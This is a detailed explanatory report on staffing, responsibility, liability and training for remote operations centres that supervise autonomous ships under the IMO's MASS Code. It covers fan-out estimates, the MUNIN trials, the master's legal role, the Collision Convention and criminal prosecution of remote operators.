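The IMO sets no maximum number of ships per operator and relies on approvals instead. Under paragraph 5.9.4 of the MASS Code, a ROC should have a separate minimum safe manning document for each ship it operates, plus a master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks across all of them. Every Administration that issued one of those documents should approve the plan.

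The master plan matters because the ships' separate documents can mislead. If the documents for six ships each call for one navigator ashore, the same person could fill all six posts and each document would still look complete. The master plan should show whether the ROC has six navigators on duty or one. If the ships fly three different flags, three governments have to accept the same staffing arrangement.

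A second ship may prompt a review of the approval, and a review makes just as much sense for a sixth or a twelfth. The ROC also needs a certificate for each ship. If one certificate lapses, the Administration should review the others it has issued for that ROC. The Code doesn't extend this review to certificates from other governments, although those governments may have relied on the same operators and equipment.

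Under Chapter 13, a workstation that shows alerts from several ships should group them by ship and let the operator transfer the alerts for selected ships to another workstation. An abnormal situation that concerns more than one ship should count as an alarm. An operator alone with six ships could take control of one in an emergency only by neglecting the other five, so these provisions would be hard to meet in a ROC without a second person within reach.

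Germany's draft of March 2025 would also have had Administrations consider, when setting manning levels, how the data link might deteriorate. The adopted chapter on manning has no such clause, though under paragraph 5.9.6 Administrations are to consider degraded states, fallback states and emergencies. The omission could matter for a ROC with many ships, because one bad link can affect all of them.

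### The fan-out formula and what it leaves out

The robotics researchers Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple way to estimate fan-out, their term for the number of robots one person can control. The estimate uses neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to get it ready to work unattended again.

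Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a ship can go 20 minutes without attention and then needs four minutes of it, the formula gives 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6 ships. The operator spends four minutes on each ship in turn and gets back to the first just as its 20 minutes run out.

This works only if the ships need attention in strict rotation, and it leaves the operator no free time during the watch. If each ship needed attention for the same share of the time but at random, the operator would be overloaded 26 per cent of the time, when two or more ships needed attention at once, and idle 33 per cent of the time, when none did.

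Better automation lowers the demand but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose each ship needs attention only 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that two or more of *n* ships need it at once is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ − *n* × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

For six ships this is 1 − 0.735 − 0.232, or about 3.3 per cent. The table compares it with the number of people the company has to employ.

| Ships per operator | Operators employed per ship | Time when two or more ships need attention | Chance that another ship needs attention when one does |
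|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.7% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.9 | 3.3% | 23% |
| 12 | 0.5 | 11.8% | 43% |

With six ships, two or more need help at once 3.3 per cent of the time, or about 16 minutes in an eight-hour watch. Whenever one ship needs help, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one of the other five needs it too. The fan-out formula would allow one operator 20 ships at this level of demand.

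Most of the job savings come from the first few ships added per operator. Going from one ship per operator to three saves 3.7 jobs per ship, while going from six to twelve saves less than half a job per ship and nearly doubles the chance of a conflict. An owner who accepts these figures has little reason to assign more than six ships to each operator, and could fairly reasonably stop at three.

Even three ships may be too many if the operator also has to do routine checks, which the 5 per cent doesn't include. In the redesigned job described earlier, the feeder's operator spent 20 minutes of every hour on checks and routine calls. Three such ships would take up the whole hour, leaving no time to deal with problems. The owner would have to automate some of the checks or have them done less often, and then show that this was safe.

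The calculation also assumes that the ships' problems are unrelated. Six feeders on the same coast can meet the same fog, and a network failure can cut off every ship using that network. A security breach at the ROC could send all its ships into a fallback state together. Suppose a shared event affects all six ships for 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year, on top of their separate problems. The share of time when two or more ships need attention rises only from 3.3 to 4.2 per cent, but all six need it at once for those 88 hours. Independent problems would affect all six at once for only one part in 64 million of the time. A ROC therefore has to plan for the shared event separately, because no realistic number of operators on duty would happen to be enough to cover it.

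The formula also does not account for problems that get worse before the operator can respond. A ship that needed one minute of attention when the alert sounded may need ten if the operator reaches it late, and by then a third ship may also need help.

### What trials and working ships have shown

The European MUNIN project also set out to test whether one operator could monitor and control six uncrewed ships at the same time. MUNIN's *Final Report Shore Control Centre* gives this as its main hypothesis and describes the tests of the centre as "mostly successful".

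*From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) gives a less reassuring account of trials with the project's prototype. Each operator had six dashboards, one per ship, each with nine coloured flags for matters such as sailing and machinery. That made 54 flags to scan. Green meant normal, yellow meant the ship needed attention and red meant it needed immediate action. Four master mariners and one engineer worked through five scenarios over two days: two engine faults, a ship that failed to give way, heavy weather, and a port approach with a change of crew.

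One operator missed an alarm because of tunnel vision and the distraction of multitasking. Another thought he could resolve the collision risk himself and later admitted that he had called the captain late. The captain then had to make the final decision about a ship he had not been following. Participants also complained that alarms gave them too little time to react, and one said "the system creates panic".

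The "mostly successful" result is a weak basis for a manning decision. Five participants are too few to establish a safe ratio of ships to operators, they had about an hour of individual practice each, and some of the software was unfinished. Man and colleagues describe each scenario as centred on one problem, so the trials are weak evidence about two ships needing attention at once. They are better evidence that an operator can struggle with a single emergency when the other ships have no problems.

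The project also never meant the figure of six to apply everywhere. *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, whose author helped draw up the framework for MUNIN's shore centre, says operators were to monitor up to six ships "during relaxed conditions". According to MUNIN's *Final Report Summary*, nautical officers and engineers ashore would take over the monitoring once the crew had released the ship, and a crew would board again before the port approach. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe likewise expects one operator to oversee several ships on long ocean passages. The feeder spends four hours a day approaching ports and much of the rest near the coast, so its owner couldn't simply apply that figure to it.

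Later simulator studies compared one ship with three. In *Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships*, Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues (2023) ran two exercises with navigators and gamers and found a higher workload with three ships. This fits the poorer performance with three ships that Veitch and colleagues observed. Display design affected how well the navigators understood the situation, and some designs were particularly hard for the novices.

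The two results agree, but neither shows how many ships one operator can watch. A comparison of one ship with three can't show whether performance falls at the second ship or the third, or how much further it would fall at six. A higher workload isn't always bad, since a second ship could help keep an underloaded operator alert. Kaarstad and colleagues' finding about displays suggests that the right number also depends on the workstation, so a ratio tested in one ROC may not hold in another.

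Commercial operators have handled up to three ships at once from shore, but only for part of the work. The Norwegian trial with three ships, which Workboat365 reported, is part of a project that Kongsberg Maritime and Wilhelmsen launched in November 2024 to move the chief engineer's work ashore. Those ships still had crews aboard, as did the two that the Japanese centre at Nishinomiya supported at once. These cases show that one shore team can support several crewed ships or monitor their machinery, but not that one person can keep the navigational watch on several uncrewed ships, which is where an owner would save the most.

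An engineer may be able to watch more ships than a navigator, partly because engine faults can allow more time to respond. An engine that runs hot may leave an engineer half an hour to find the cause, while a ship on a collision course may leave a navigator two minutes. A ROC could reasonably have one engineer for six ships and one navigator for two. The manning documents should state a ratio for each job, because a single figure for the whole centre would not show the tighter limit for navigators.

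### Sharing the ships among several people

The most obvious safeguard is a reserve operator, who can take a second ship when the first operator is busy. With two people available for six ships, there are too few operators only when three or more ships need attention at once. If each ship needs attention 5 per cent of the time, that happens 0.2 per cent of the time, compared with 3.3 per cent for a shortage with one operator. However, the company has to pay twice as many people.

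Operators who share ships need fewer people in reserve. Suppose two operators each have six ships of their own. For 6.4 per cent of the time, two or more ships need attention from the same operator, even though the other may be free. If they share all 12 ships, three or more need attention only 2.0 per cent of the time. Adding a third person as a shared reserve reduces the time when ships in need outnumber people to 0.2 per cent. Giving each operator a separate reserve achieves about the same result but takes four people instead of three.

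*Intelligent Operator Support Concepts for Shore Control Centers* (2022) develops this idea as a "many-to-many" arrangement, where several operators supervise several ships and an algorithm continually reallocates tasks to suit each operator's mental capacity. The proposal assumes ships that no longer need permanent supervision, with people intervening only in extreme and very rare situations. The feeder is far from meeting that assumption. Moving a ship between operators also takes time, and under the Code remote operators should be fully familiar with a ship before they take responsibility for a watch. Sharing will probably work best with sister ships on the same coast, but those ships are also the most likely to run into fog at the same time.

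A company can also plan the voyages so that busy periods don't overlap. Suppose a later version of the feeder had no officers aboard and needed an operator's undivided attention during its four approach hours a day. If three such ships arrived at random times, two or more would be approaching port together 7 per cent of the time, or nearly two hours a day. With staggered arrivals, the three would need 12 separate hours, which leaves gaps to absorb delays. Six ships would need all 24, so the first late ship would cause an overlap. Port conditions also constrain the schedule, because several ships may have to wait for the same tide or berth. The ROC could have one of them slow down at sea, where waiting is usually safer than in the approach channel.

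Other designs separate monitoring from intervention. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* treats active and passive supervision as different operator roles. A ROC could have one active supervisor for six ships and two people on standby. If one ship needed steering, someone on standby could take over while the supervisor kept watching the other five.

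The MUNIN prototype divided the work in a similar way. The operator watched, a supervisor assigned help, and a captain or engineer dealt with the problem. Man and colleagues found that this added delays, because no rule told the operator when to ask for help and the captain started with no picture of the situation. A company could fix the first problem by requiring the operator to call for help at the yellow flag, before the situation becomes critical. It could ease the second by giving the standby navigator a live view of any ship with a yellow flag. Neither change would address Porathe's worry that operators who seldom intervene may lose their skills and their feel for how a ship behaves. Swapping roles from one watch to the next would at least spread the practice among the staff.

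### How long should a watch ashore last?

Under the Code, a ROC should have enough qualified remote operators to cover every watch. The Code also has general provisions on fatigue and rest, but it sets no maximum length for a watch ashore.

Attention fades during long, quiet monitoring, which argues for short watches. But every change of watch requires a handover, and the handover grows with the number of ships. If the outgoing operator needs five minutes to explain each ship, the extra staff time per day is:

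| Length of watch | Handovers a day | One ship | Six ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 6 | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
| 8 hours | 3 | 15 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 12 hours | 2 | 10 minutes | 1 hour |

A company with six ships per operator thus has a reason to prefer 12-hour watches, which are the hardest to stay alert through. It might also want to shorten the handover, but an operator who isn't told about a faulty camera on one ship may trust its picture all night. An eight-hour shift in which the operator on watch and a reserve operator swap places every two hours would be a sensible compromise. The reserve would already know the ships, so each handover could be short.

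Working ashore could leave remote operators better or worse rested than the mates they replace, depending largely on the roster. A mate can walk from the bridge to a cabin in a minute, but noise, the ship's motion or a call for help with mooring may interrupt the mate's sleep. A remote operator sleeps at home, away from the ship's noise and motion, but has to travel there. With an hour's journey each way, a 12-hour shift leaves ten hours for meals, family and sleep, although the roster shows 12 hours of rest. An eight-hour shift leaves 14 hours. Ships need watching at four in the morning whether the person on watch is aboard or ashore, and a company that plans by average workload may be tempted to give the night operator more ships because the harbours are quiet.

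Shipboard records are a poor guide for owners who want to compare these hours with conditions aboard. In 2020, researchers at the World Maritime University described a "culture of adjustment" in which seafarers alter their records of work and rest so that they appear to comply with the rules. If a mate works 80 hours in a week but writes down 70, while a remote operator works 75 and the computer logs all of them, the operator's job will wrongly appear more tiring.

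Log-in times would make it harder to under-record hours at a workstation, but they wouldn't capture calls a reserve operator answers at home at night or reports an operator finishes after logging out. STCW already requires compensatory rest for on-call seafarers whose rest is disturbed by call-outs, and a ROC that relies on reserves at home should apply the same rule to them. Paragraph 5.9.5 of the Code expects the company to keep records showing that it complies with its manning documents. Those records should include every call-out and the number of ships each operator had at the time, because otherwise a 12-hour night with one ship would look the same as one with six.

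## Who is responsible for an automated ship?

A roster can show who was on duty in a ROC, but not who answers for the ship. On a conventional ship that person is the master, and the IMO has kept this arrangement for autonomous ones. Under paragraph 8.7.3 of the MASS Code, every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene. Chapter 14 adds the details:

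| Paragraph | The rule in plainer words |
|---|---|
| 14.2.1.10 | The master is responsible for safe operation at all times |
| 14.2.1.11 | The master may be aboard or at a ROC |
| 14.2.1.12 | If crew or other persons are aboard, the master should be aboard too |
| 14.2.1.13 | Several masters may take turns during one voyage |
| 14.2.1.14 | Only one master is responsible at any given time |
| 14.2.1.15 | A new master at a ROC needs time to become fully familiar with the ship before assuming responsibility |

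Software can't be the master. The feeder has ten people aboard, so its master should be aboard even when software or the remote operations centre (ROC) is steering.

"Responsible" can mean having a duty to keep the ship safe, or having to answer for an accident afterwards. These clauses establish the duty but leave most of the consequences to other law. The law firm Hill Dickinson's commentary, *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping*, notes that the Code "does not address or allocate liability".

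### What the older law adds

Under article 94 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), a state must ensure that each ship flying its flag has a suitably qualified master and officers in charge, and a crew appropriate in number and skill for the ship and its equipment. The article doesn't specify where the master has to be, so a master ashore can fit the wording. A ship with no crew is harder to reconcile with it. One could argue that zero is an appropriate number for a ship whose equipment needs nobody aboard, or that the treaty's drafters assumed there would be a crew. The IMO can't settle this with a voluntary code, and it accepts in the preamble to the MASS Code that autonomous ships must conform to UNCLOS.

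Article 94 also obliges the flag state to exercise jurisdiction over the ship and its master, officers and crew. If the master works in a ROC in another country, the flag state's surveyors should inspect the ROC under the Code, but they need the host country's consent to do so. The flag state should make sure of that consent before approving the ROC.

The master's overriding authority protects safety decisions from commercial pressure. Under SOLAS, neither the owner nor the company may prevent the master from taking a decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary for safety. Under the MASS Code, companies should maintain this principle. The master's authority may need more protection ashore, where the master could be working near a manager who wants the ship to arrive on time. For example, the company could block managers' computer accounts from changing the ship's route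 or speed.

The collision regulations also depend on human judgement about good seamanship. Under Rule 8, action to avoid a collision must show due regard for it. Rule 2 does not excuse neglecting a precaution that the ordinary practice of seamen requires, and it allows departures from the other rules to avoid immediate danger. A designer can program a minimum passing distance, but a good seafarer might also slow down near a group of children learning to sail, even if the ship would keep that distance.

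If software steers the ship, the master's seamanship lies largely in deciding when to let it. A master who leaves the system on among dinghies may be neglecting an ordinary precaution, even if the system then follows every rule programmed into it. Courts will have to work out what counts as ordinary practice for remote masters, because so few people have done the job.

### A master aboard while the ROC steers

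If the feeder's remote operator is steering by agreement with the bridge while the master sleeps, the master is still responsible. Masters already remain responsible while a mate keeps the watch or a harbour pilot gives steering orders. But the mate and the pilot, unlike the remote operator, are on the bridge, where the master can interrupt them.

In the handover procedure described earlier, control moves only when both the bridge and the ROC confirm. If the operator failed or refused to confirm, the master couldn't get the steering back but would still be responsible for the ship. The owner should therefore let the master take control without the ROC's agreement. The Code's provision on immediate override supports this.

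The master also needs to say in advance what the operator may do. In May 2026 the IMO's safety committee agreed that the Code didn't need separate provisions on delegating the master's duties "at this stage". Companies can use the master's standing orders, the written instructions that mates already follow. The feeder's orders could tell the operator to call the master if visibility falls below three miles. If the operator ignored that order and hit a buoy while the master was asleep, it would be unfair to blame the master for the steering, but the master might still have to explain the decision to go to bed when fog was forecast.

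### Survivors on an uncrewed ship

Suppose a later version of the feeder sails without a crew and picks up four people from a sinking yacht. Article 98 of UNCLOS requires states to make masters help people in danger at sea, as far as they can without serious danger to the ship, crew or passengers. Chapter 21 of the IMO's Code applies this duty to uncrewed ships, which should have a rescue plan, equipment that works without a crew, a safe place for survivors and a way for survivors to talk to the ROC.

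On a literal reading of paragraph 14.2.1.12, the master should be aboard once the ship picks up survivors, because it then has persons on board. No clause exempts survivors, and the master may be hundreds of miles away. The provision for talking to the ROC suggests that the drafters didn't expect a master aboard in this situation. The sensible reading is that the location rule governs planned operations and doesn't stop a ship from rescuing anyone.

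The Code's definition of "third parties" doesn't resolve the problem, because it includes both people in distress and maintenance workers aboard, for whom a company could plan to have a master present. The owner should ask the Administration to write an exception for survivors into the ship's approval documents. The rescue plan should provide for moving survivors to a crewed ship or ashore as soon as possible.

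### A fire at the ROC

Changing masters is hardest when the old one has to leave in a hurry. Suppose the ROC that runs the uncrewed feeder catches fire and a second ROC takes over:

| Time | Event | Who or what has control | Master |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The fire alarm sounds | First ROC | First master |
| 02:02 | Staff evacuate and the ship enters its fallback state | Navigation system | First master, without screens |
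| 02:04 | The second ROC connects | Second ROC | First master, by telephone |
| 02:20 | The relief accepts command | Second ROC | Second master |

The Code provides for the safe transfer of operation during an emergency at a remote operations centre (ROC) and for the new master to have enough time to become familiar with the ship. The company in this example met both provisions, but for 18 minutes the responsible master could not intervene directly. Transferring command at 02:04 would have cut this period to two minutes, but the new master would have taken charge without understanding the situation.

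A better arrangement is to keep a relief master on call at the second ROC and brief them about the ship at the start of every watch. The company also needs to name a successor in case the master is injured. On a conventional ship, command passes to the chief mate, who is next in rank. The MASS Code has no equivalent rule for a ROC, and the two centres might belong to different companies, each with its own ranks.

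### May one master command several ships?

An operator watching several ships is on duty only until the watch ends, while a master commanding them is responsible day and night. A joint working group of IMO committees supported in principle the idea of one master for several autonomous ships, but wanted a detailed discussion of the circumstances. The safety committee agreed. By March 2025 that discussion hadn't taken place, according to Germany's draft submission. Germany and its co-sponsors wanted the voluntary Code to keep the existing requirements and the IMO to return to the question during the experience-building phase.

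The adopted Code neither permits nor forbids one person being master of several ships at once. The rule that only one master should be responsible for a ship at a time does not limit how many ships a master can have, so one person could be master of six ships without breaking it.

The rules on location limit when one master can command several ships. The master of a ship with people aboard should be on that ship, so nobody can command two such ships at once. The master of an uncrewed ship should be either aboard it or at a ROC, so a master aboard another ship could not command it. On a literal reading, a master can therefore command several ships only from a ROC and only while nobody is aboard any of them. If one of them picked up survivors, either that ship or the others would need a new master.

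Rest is another obstacle. If each ship needed a decision from its master once every three nights on average, a master with six ships would have to wake up twice a night. Several masters may take turns on one voyage, so a company could solve this with shifts, but each handover would then cover six ships.

The Code does not address having one master for more than one ship, so an Administration could approve the arrangement through the manning documents. It would be wiser to refuse for now, at least for ships that could need urgent decisions at the same time. The master's role exists so that each ship has one person who puts its safety first, and a master with two ships in trouble would have to choose which to neglect.

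### Who pays, who manages and who is to blame?

An accident raises separate questions of legal, managerial and moral responsibility. Suppose the feeder's navigation system mistakes another vessel for a buoy, the officer takes over too late and they collide:

| Kind of responsibility | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Who must pay or face a penalty? | The feeder's owner pays |
| Managerial | Whose job was it to prevent this, and who must fix it? | The manager who postponed a software update |
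| Moral | Who deserves blame? | Perhaps the manager, and perhaps nobody on the bridge |

Many maritime countries follow the Collision Convention of 1910, which divides the cost of the damage according to fault. Suppose the feeder suffers €2 million in damage and the other vessel €5 million, and a court assigns 70 per cent of the fault to the feeder. The feeder's owner owes 70 per cent of €5 million, or €3.5 million. The other owner owes 30 per cent of €2 million, or €0.6 million. The feeder's owner therefore pays the difference of €2.9 million. The owner normally pays rather than the officer, because the law attaches the fault to the ship.

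If neither ship was at fault, each owner bears their own loss. This could be a problem with autonomous systems. If the software made an error that careful people could not have foreseen, found or corrected, the owner of the other vessel might be unable to prove that any person was at fault, and would then have to bear the whole €5 million.

Strict liability would avoid this by making the feeder's owner pay regardless of fault. At the IMO session that adopted the Code, one state wanted the preamble to emphasise liability, including possible strict liability for ships with more autonomy, but the adopted preamble doesn't mention it. Shipowners already face strict liability for some kinds of pollution. A similar regime for hazardous cargoes, with compulsory insurance, should take effect in November 2027, according to the *LEG 113 meeting summary* (2026) by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's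 ship registry.

Strict liability, under which the owner pays regardless of fault, is clearly better for the victim because nobody has to reconstruct what the software did. Owners could reasonably object to paying for a developer's mistake, or to facing worse terms than the owner of a crewed ship would for the same accident. They could insure against the cost and try to recover it from the developer. But strict liability wouldn't show whether anyone had done their job badly.

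### What the companies and the developer owe

Most managerial duties fall on the company that operates the ship. Under the IMO's Code, it should document how it divides tasks between itself, the ship and any ROC. Its safety management system should cover the stress on everyone involved and who is responsible for interactions between people and systems. These duties matter to the master, who can't hire another operator or redesign a display during a voyage.

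An owner may prefer to buy remote operation from a specialist. Under paragraph 11.3, the Administration can let such a remote operation management company have its own safety management system. The company needs a document of compliance, and each of its ROCs needs a management certificate.

The ship then has two sets of procedures, which may conflict. The owner's manual might require an operator to take control at once in an emergency, while the ROC company's manual requires a call to the bridge first. The ROC's certificate should clarify how the two systems relate, but the Code doesn't specify which prevails. The owner's manual is the natural choice, since the ROC's system should preserve the safety level that the ship's system established. The contract should confirm this and give the master the same authority over both companies. Otherwise, a master who works for the ROC company might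 hesitate to stop a ship whose owner is an important customer.

Software developers have duties too. Under paragraph 10.5, those who develop, deploy or operate software should be able to account for its performance throughout its life. The software should be auditable and traceable to them. These duties are harder to enforce than those of shipping companies, because a developer doesn't hold a certificate that an Administration can withdraw. The owner should write them into the purchase contract, including prompt notice of known defects and access to the history of each version.

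Directive 2024/2853, which European Union countries have to apply from December 2026, will make some software developers directly liable. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of negligence. People can claim for injuries and some damage to property, but businesses cannot. An injured deckhand might therefore be able to claim from the developer, while the owner of a damaged ship would have to rely on a contract or other law.

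### Logs that make blame traceable

Under paragraph 9.10, the logs should contain enough detail to restore a complete record of operations, including remote operations and automated decisions. Suppose two logs cover the same collision with a fishing boat:

| Time | Basic log | Full log |
|---|---|---|
| 03:10:05 | No entry | System detects the boat and classifies it as a buoy |
| 03:12:40 | Alarm sounds | System corrects the classification and sounds the alarm |
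| 03:12:48 | Officer acknowledges the alarm | Officer acknowledges the alarm |
| 03:13:45 | Officer starts to turn | Officer starts to turn |
| 03:14:10 | Collision | Collision |

The basic log makes it look as if the officer wasted 65 of the 90 seconds available. The full log shows the system had been tracking the boat for 155 seconds before sounding the alarm. An investigator could still ask why the officer took so long, but would also have to ask why the system made the mistake.

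Data logged aboard should survive an accident, and a ROC should keep its data in tamper-proof storage. The Administration and accident investigators can ask for the logs, but the Code gives no such right to an injured person or to an officer accused of causing the accident. The 30-day minimum storage period is short, since the Collision Convention generally allows two years to bring a claim. Companies should keep the relevant data after every accident or serious near miss until any claims are over.

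The crew list is another useful record. Germany's draft would have required the company to issue one naming the remote operators as well as the people aboard. The adopted chapter on manning doesn't include this requirement, so the company should add the operators' names to its manning records. Otherwise, an investigator may know that the course was changed from "workstation 4" but not who was sitting there.

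### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people can blame the nearest human operator for an automated system's failure, even though that person had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

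Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a valve was stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed, and their response made the situation worse. On flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots failed to regain control. People made serious mistakes in both cases, but the term "human error" leaves out the confusing instruments and the sudden handover of a difficult task to the pilots.

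The rule that the master is always responsible could have the same effect. The master is easy to identify, while fault in the software may be spread among programmers, testers and managers in several companies. Even if the owner approved a system that gave the master 33 seconds to avoid a fast ferry, the master would still be the obvious person to question after a collision.

The rule also has advantages. A coastguard knows whom to call, the crew know whose orders to follow, and one person has the authority to refuse an unsafe voyage. Without a master, each company could say that another was in charge. The way to avoid a crumple zone is to keep the master's duty but make blame depend on what the master could have done.

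Some masters who are blamed are at fault. The judge found that the Solong's master had a working ship and plenty of time but didn't keep a lookout. Elish's idea is a reason to examine the whole system, but investigators who do so will sometimes still conclude that the person on watch was responsible.

### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven address the other side of the problem, which is how people can remain properly in control of a system that acts by itself. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) grew out of a debate about autonomous weapons. They propose two conditions:

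- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to steer the ship by hand. If the feeder's operator approves 50 manoeuvres a night by pressing "accept" without understanding them, the operator formally decides everything but has little meaningful control. If the system slowed down near the sailing school because its designers had considered children in small boats, it would be tracking a good reason even though nobody intervened.

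For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the person who meets the tracing condition may be a designer or a manager. The Code also requires a master, even if someone else understands the system better. An owner could satisfy the Code by appointing a qualified master but still fail the tracing condition if nobody, including the master, understood how the software determined the ship's turns.

The conditions are hard to turn into a test. A surveyor can check whether an override button works, but would struggle to check whether a system responds to all the relevant moral reasons. It would be more practical to test particular cases, such as swimmers, lifeboats and small sailing boats, and to ask the people responsible to explain what the system will do in each.

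### When is it fair to blame the master?

To blame a master for not turning, one has to claim that a reasonable master in the same position would have turned. That claim fails if the master couldn't have known that a turn was necessary, had no time to make it, wasn't free to order it or hadn't had the training to recognise the danger. A master therefore needs information, time, authority and competence. The first three can be missing even when the master is highly skilled:

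| What the master needs | How it could be missing on the feeder | Who should answer for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The display shows "ready" while salt covers a camera | The designer, and the owner who accepted the display |
| Time | A ferry appears 33 seconds before the last safe moment to turn | The owner who chose that route for autonomous navigation |
| Authority | The ROC can refuse to return the steering | The owner and the ROC company |
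| Competence | An update changes how the system gives way, without any training | The company that installed the update |

The IMO's Code has provisions on all four but doesn't connect them to the master's responsibility. The master remains responsible even if the company has failed to supply one of the four.

Strength in one of the four conditions can't make up for the complete absence of another. For example, an expert master with full authority can't avoid a ship that no sensor has detected. Meeting all four conditions doesn't prove blame either, since a master may meet them, make a reasonable decision and still have an accident.

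Masters can also bear some responsibility for a training gap if they switch on a system knowing that the bridge team hasn't been trained on an update to it. How much depends on how free they were to refuse. If the company has ignored written complaints and threatened to replace the master, more of the blame belongs to the company. Masters should put such objections in writing, and companies should keep them with the ship's records.

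### Where shipmasters, unions, industry and states stand

The International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations (IFSMA) and the International Transport Workers' Federation co-sponsored Germany's draft. They supported one responsible master per ship, a master aboard whenever people are aboard, and caution about putting one master in charge of several ships. IFSMA's *New international framework to regulate MASS* repeats the IMO's announcement that the master keeps overall responsibility "even if not on board the ship".

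Uncertainty is the main worry for shipping companies. Hill Dickinson writes that people in the industry have raised concerns since 2017 about who the master is and how to divide responsibility between ship and shore. The chapter 14 rules make it fairly clear who the master is, but the division of responsibility depends on each company's documents and contracts.

States disagree about whether flag-state control is enough. The state that raised strict liability also reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters. Under the adopted Code, the flag state's Administration issues provisional certificates for trials, though before adoption there was a question over whether the coastal state should do so instead. Others told the IMO that the experience-building phase should carefully assess the roles of the master and the ROC, and consider coastal states, port states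 and the countries that supply seafarers.

The IMO's Legal Committee, which deals with liability and the treatment of seafarers, has moved slowly. In March 2025 it approved a report from the joint working group and revised its plan for autonomous ships, according to IMO's *Legal Committee, 112th session (LEG 112)* (2025). In April 2026 it revised the plan again but rejected a proposal to set up a working group at its next session, because the Code was still unfinished. LISCR reports that one view at that meeting was that autonomous ships must not weaken the legal link between a ship and its flag state. The Code was adopted a month later, so the committee could reconsider a working group.

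At the same meeting, the committee widened a separate project on liability for alternative fuels to include new "technologies". LISCR gives nuclear propulsion as an example, so the change isn't evidence that the committee plans new liability rules for autonomous ships.

### Prosecuting someone who was never aboard

National criminal laws are often written as if the person who endangers a ship is on it. Section 58 of the UK's Merchant Shipping Act 1995, as enacted, makes it an offence for a master or seaman to endanger a ship or people through a breach of duty, but covers only what they do "on board his ship or in its immediate vicinity". The Act defines a master as a person with command or charge of a ship, which could include someone ashore, but a seaman as someone who works on board. A remote master 100 miles away might therefore count as a master and still fall outside the offence, while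 a remote operator below that rank would probably meet neither the definition of a seaman nor the location requirement.

Remote operators could still face prosecution. Gross negligence manslaughter, the English offence of which the Solong's master was convicted, doesn't require the offender to be aboard. A remote operator who owed people at sea a duty of care could commit it from an office if an exceptionally bad breach of that duty caused a death. Prosecutors can also charge a company with corporate manslaughter if senior managers' failings played a substantial part in a gross breach. A remote operator could therefore face a manslaughter charge after a death, but no charge under section 58 after similar conduct that killed nobody.

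Other countries have concentrated on making trials possible. South Korea's law on autonomous ships, in force since January 2025, lets approved projects depart from some rules on ship safety and crewing. Such exemptions help companies test ships, but they don't by themselves settle who would be prosecuted after a fatal accident.

It may also be unclear which country can prosecute. Under article 97 of UNCLOS, only the flag state or the person's own country may prosecute the master or anyone else "in the service of the ship" after a collision on the high seas. Suppose a Filipino operator in Norway steers a Liberian ship into a yacht in mid-Atlantic. On the plain wording, Liberia or the Philippines could prosecute but Norway could not, although the operator, the workstation and much of the evidence are in Norway. Norway might argue that the article was meant for people aboard ships and doesn't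 limit its power over conduct in its own territory.

Remote operators may also lack protections that seafarers have. In 2024, the IMO and the International Labour Organization issued guidelines on the fair treatment of seafarers detained on suspicion of crimes. Delegates at the Legal Committee's April meeting said that seafarers still face arbitrary detention and long proceedings, according to LISCR. If a country doesn't regard a remote operator as a seafarer, its police may see no reason to follow the guidelines. Governments could fix this without a new treaty by applying the guidelines to anyone who does a seafarer's job from shore.

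## What training and experience does a remote operator need?

Police may not treat a remote operator as a seafarer, but under the MASS Code the operator should be at least as well qualified as one. Section 14.4 starts from the STCW standards for seafarers and adds training for the new work:

| Who | What they should have | What the Code leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operators | Qualifications at a level no lower than STCW | Whether this means an STCW certificate |
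| Remote operators | Extra training in remote operation, with an evaluation | Length, syllabus and pass mark |
| Remote operators | Familiarisation with each ship and with the ROC | How long it should take |
| Crew aboard | STCW qualifications and training in the ship's new systems | Who trains and tests them |
| Both groups | Joint drills for emergencies and system failures | How often |

An officer normally needs at least 12 months of approved sea service during training, as well as courses and an assessment, to take charge of a navigational watch on a ship of 500 gross tons or more. A remote operator doing the same job would therefore usually have spent about a year at sea.

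Paragraph 14.1.2 makes this less certain, because under it the Administration "may" consider STCW's standards for roles in a ROC, while another paragraph makes those standards a minimum. The two can reasonably be read together to mean that the Administration decides which STCW standard matches each job ashore, then accepts nothing lower. Even so, a "level not less than" STCW need not mean an STCW certificate. One flag state could insist on the certificate while another accepted a course ashore that it judged equally demanding. Germany's draft of March 2025 would have given flag states less discretion by requiring operators on watch to be qualified "as if they were seafarers serving on board a seagoing ship", but the adopted chapter doesn't contain those words.

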